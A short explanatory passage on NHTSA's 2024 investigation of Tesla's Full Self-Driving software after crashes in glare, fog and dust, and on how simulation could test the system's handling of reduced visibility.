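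In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, after four reported crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The opening document records these reports but does not establish that a defect caused the crashes. The software also required a driver to supervise it, so the driver's attention is relevant to the crashes, as it was in Tempe.

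NHTSA set out to examine whether the software can detect and respond to reduced visibility. This question concerns a monitor as well as an environment model. Simulated drives with glare and fog could reveal crashes of this type if the simulator reproduced how glare affects the real camera. A weather report would not be enough to keep the car within its limits, because glare depends on the road's direction and the sun's height, and can begin at the next bend.
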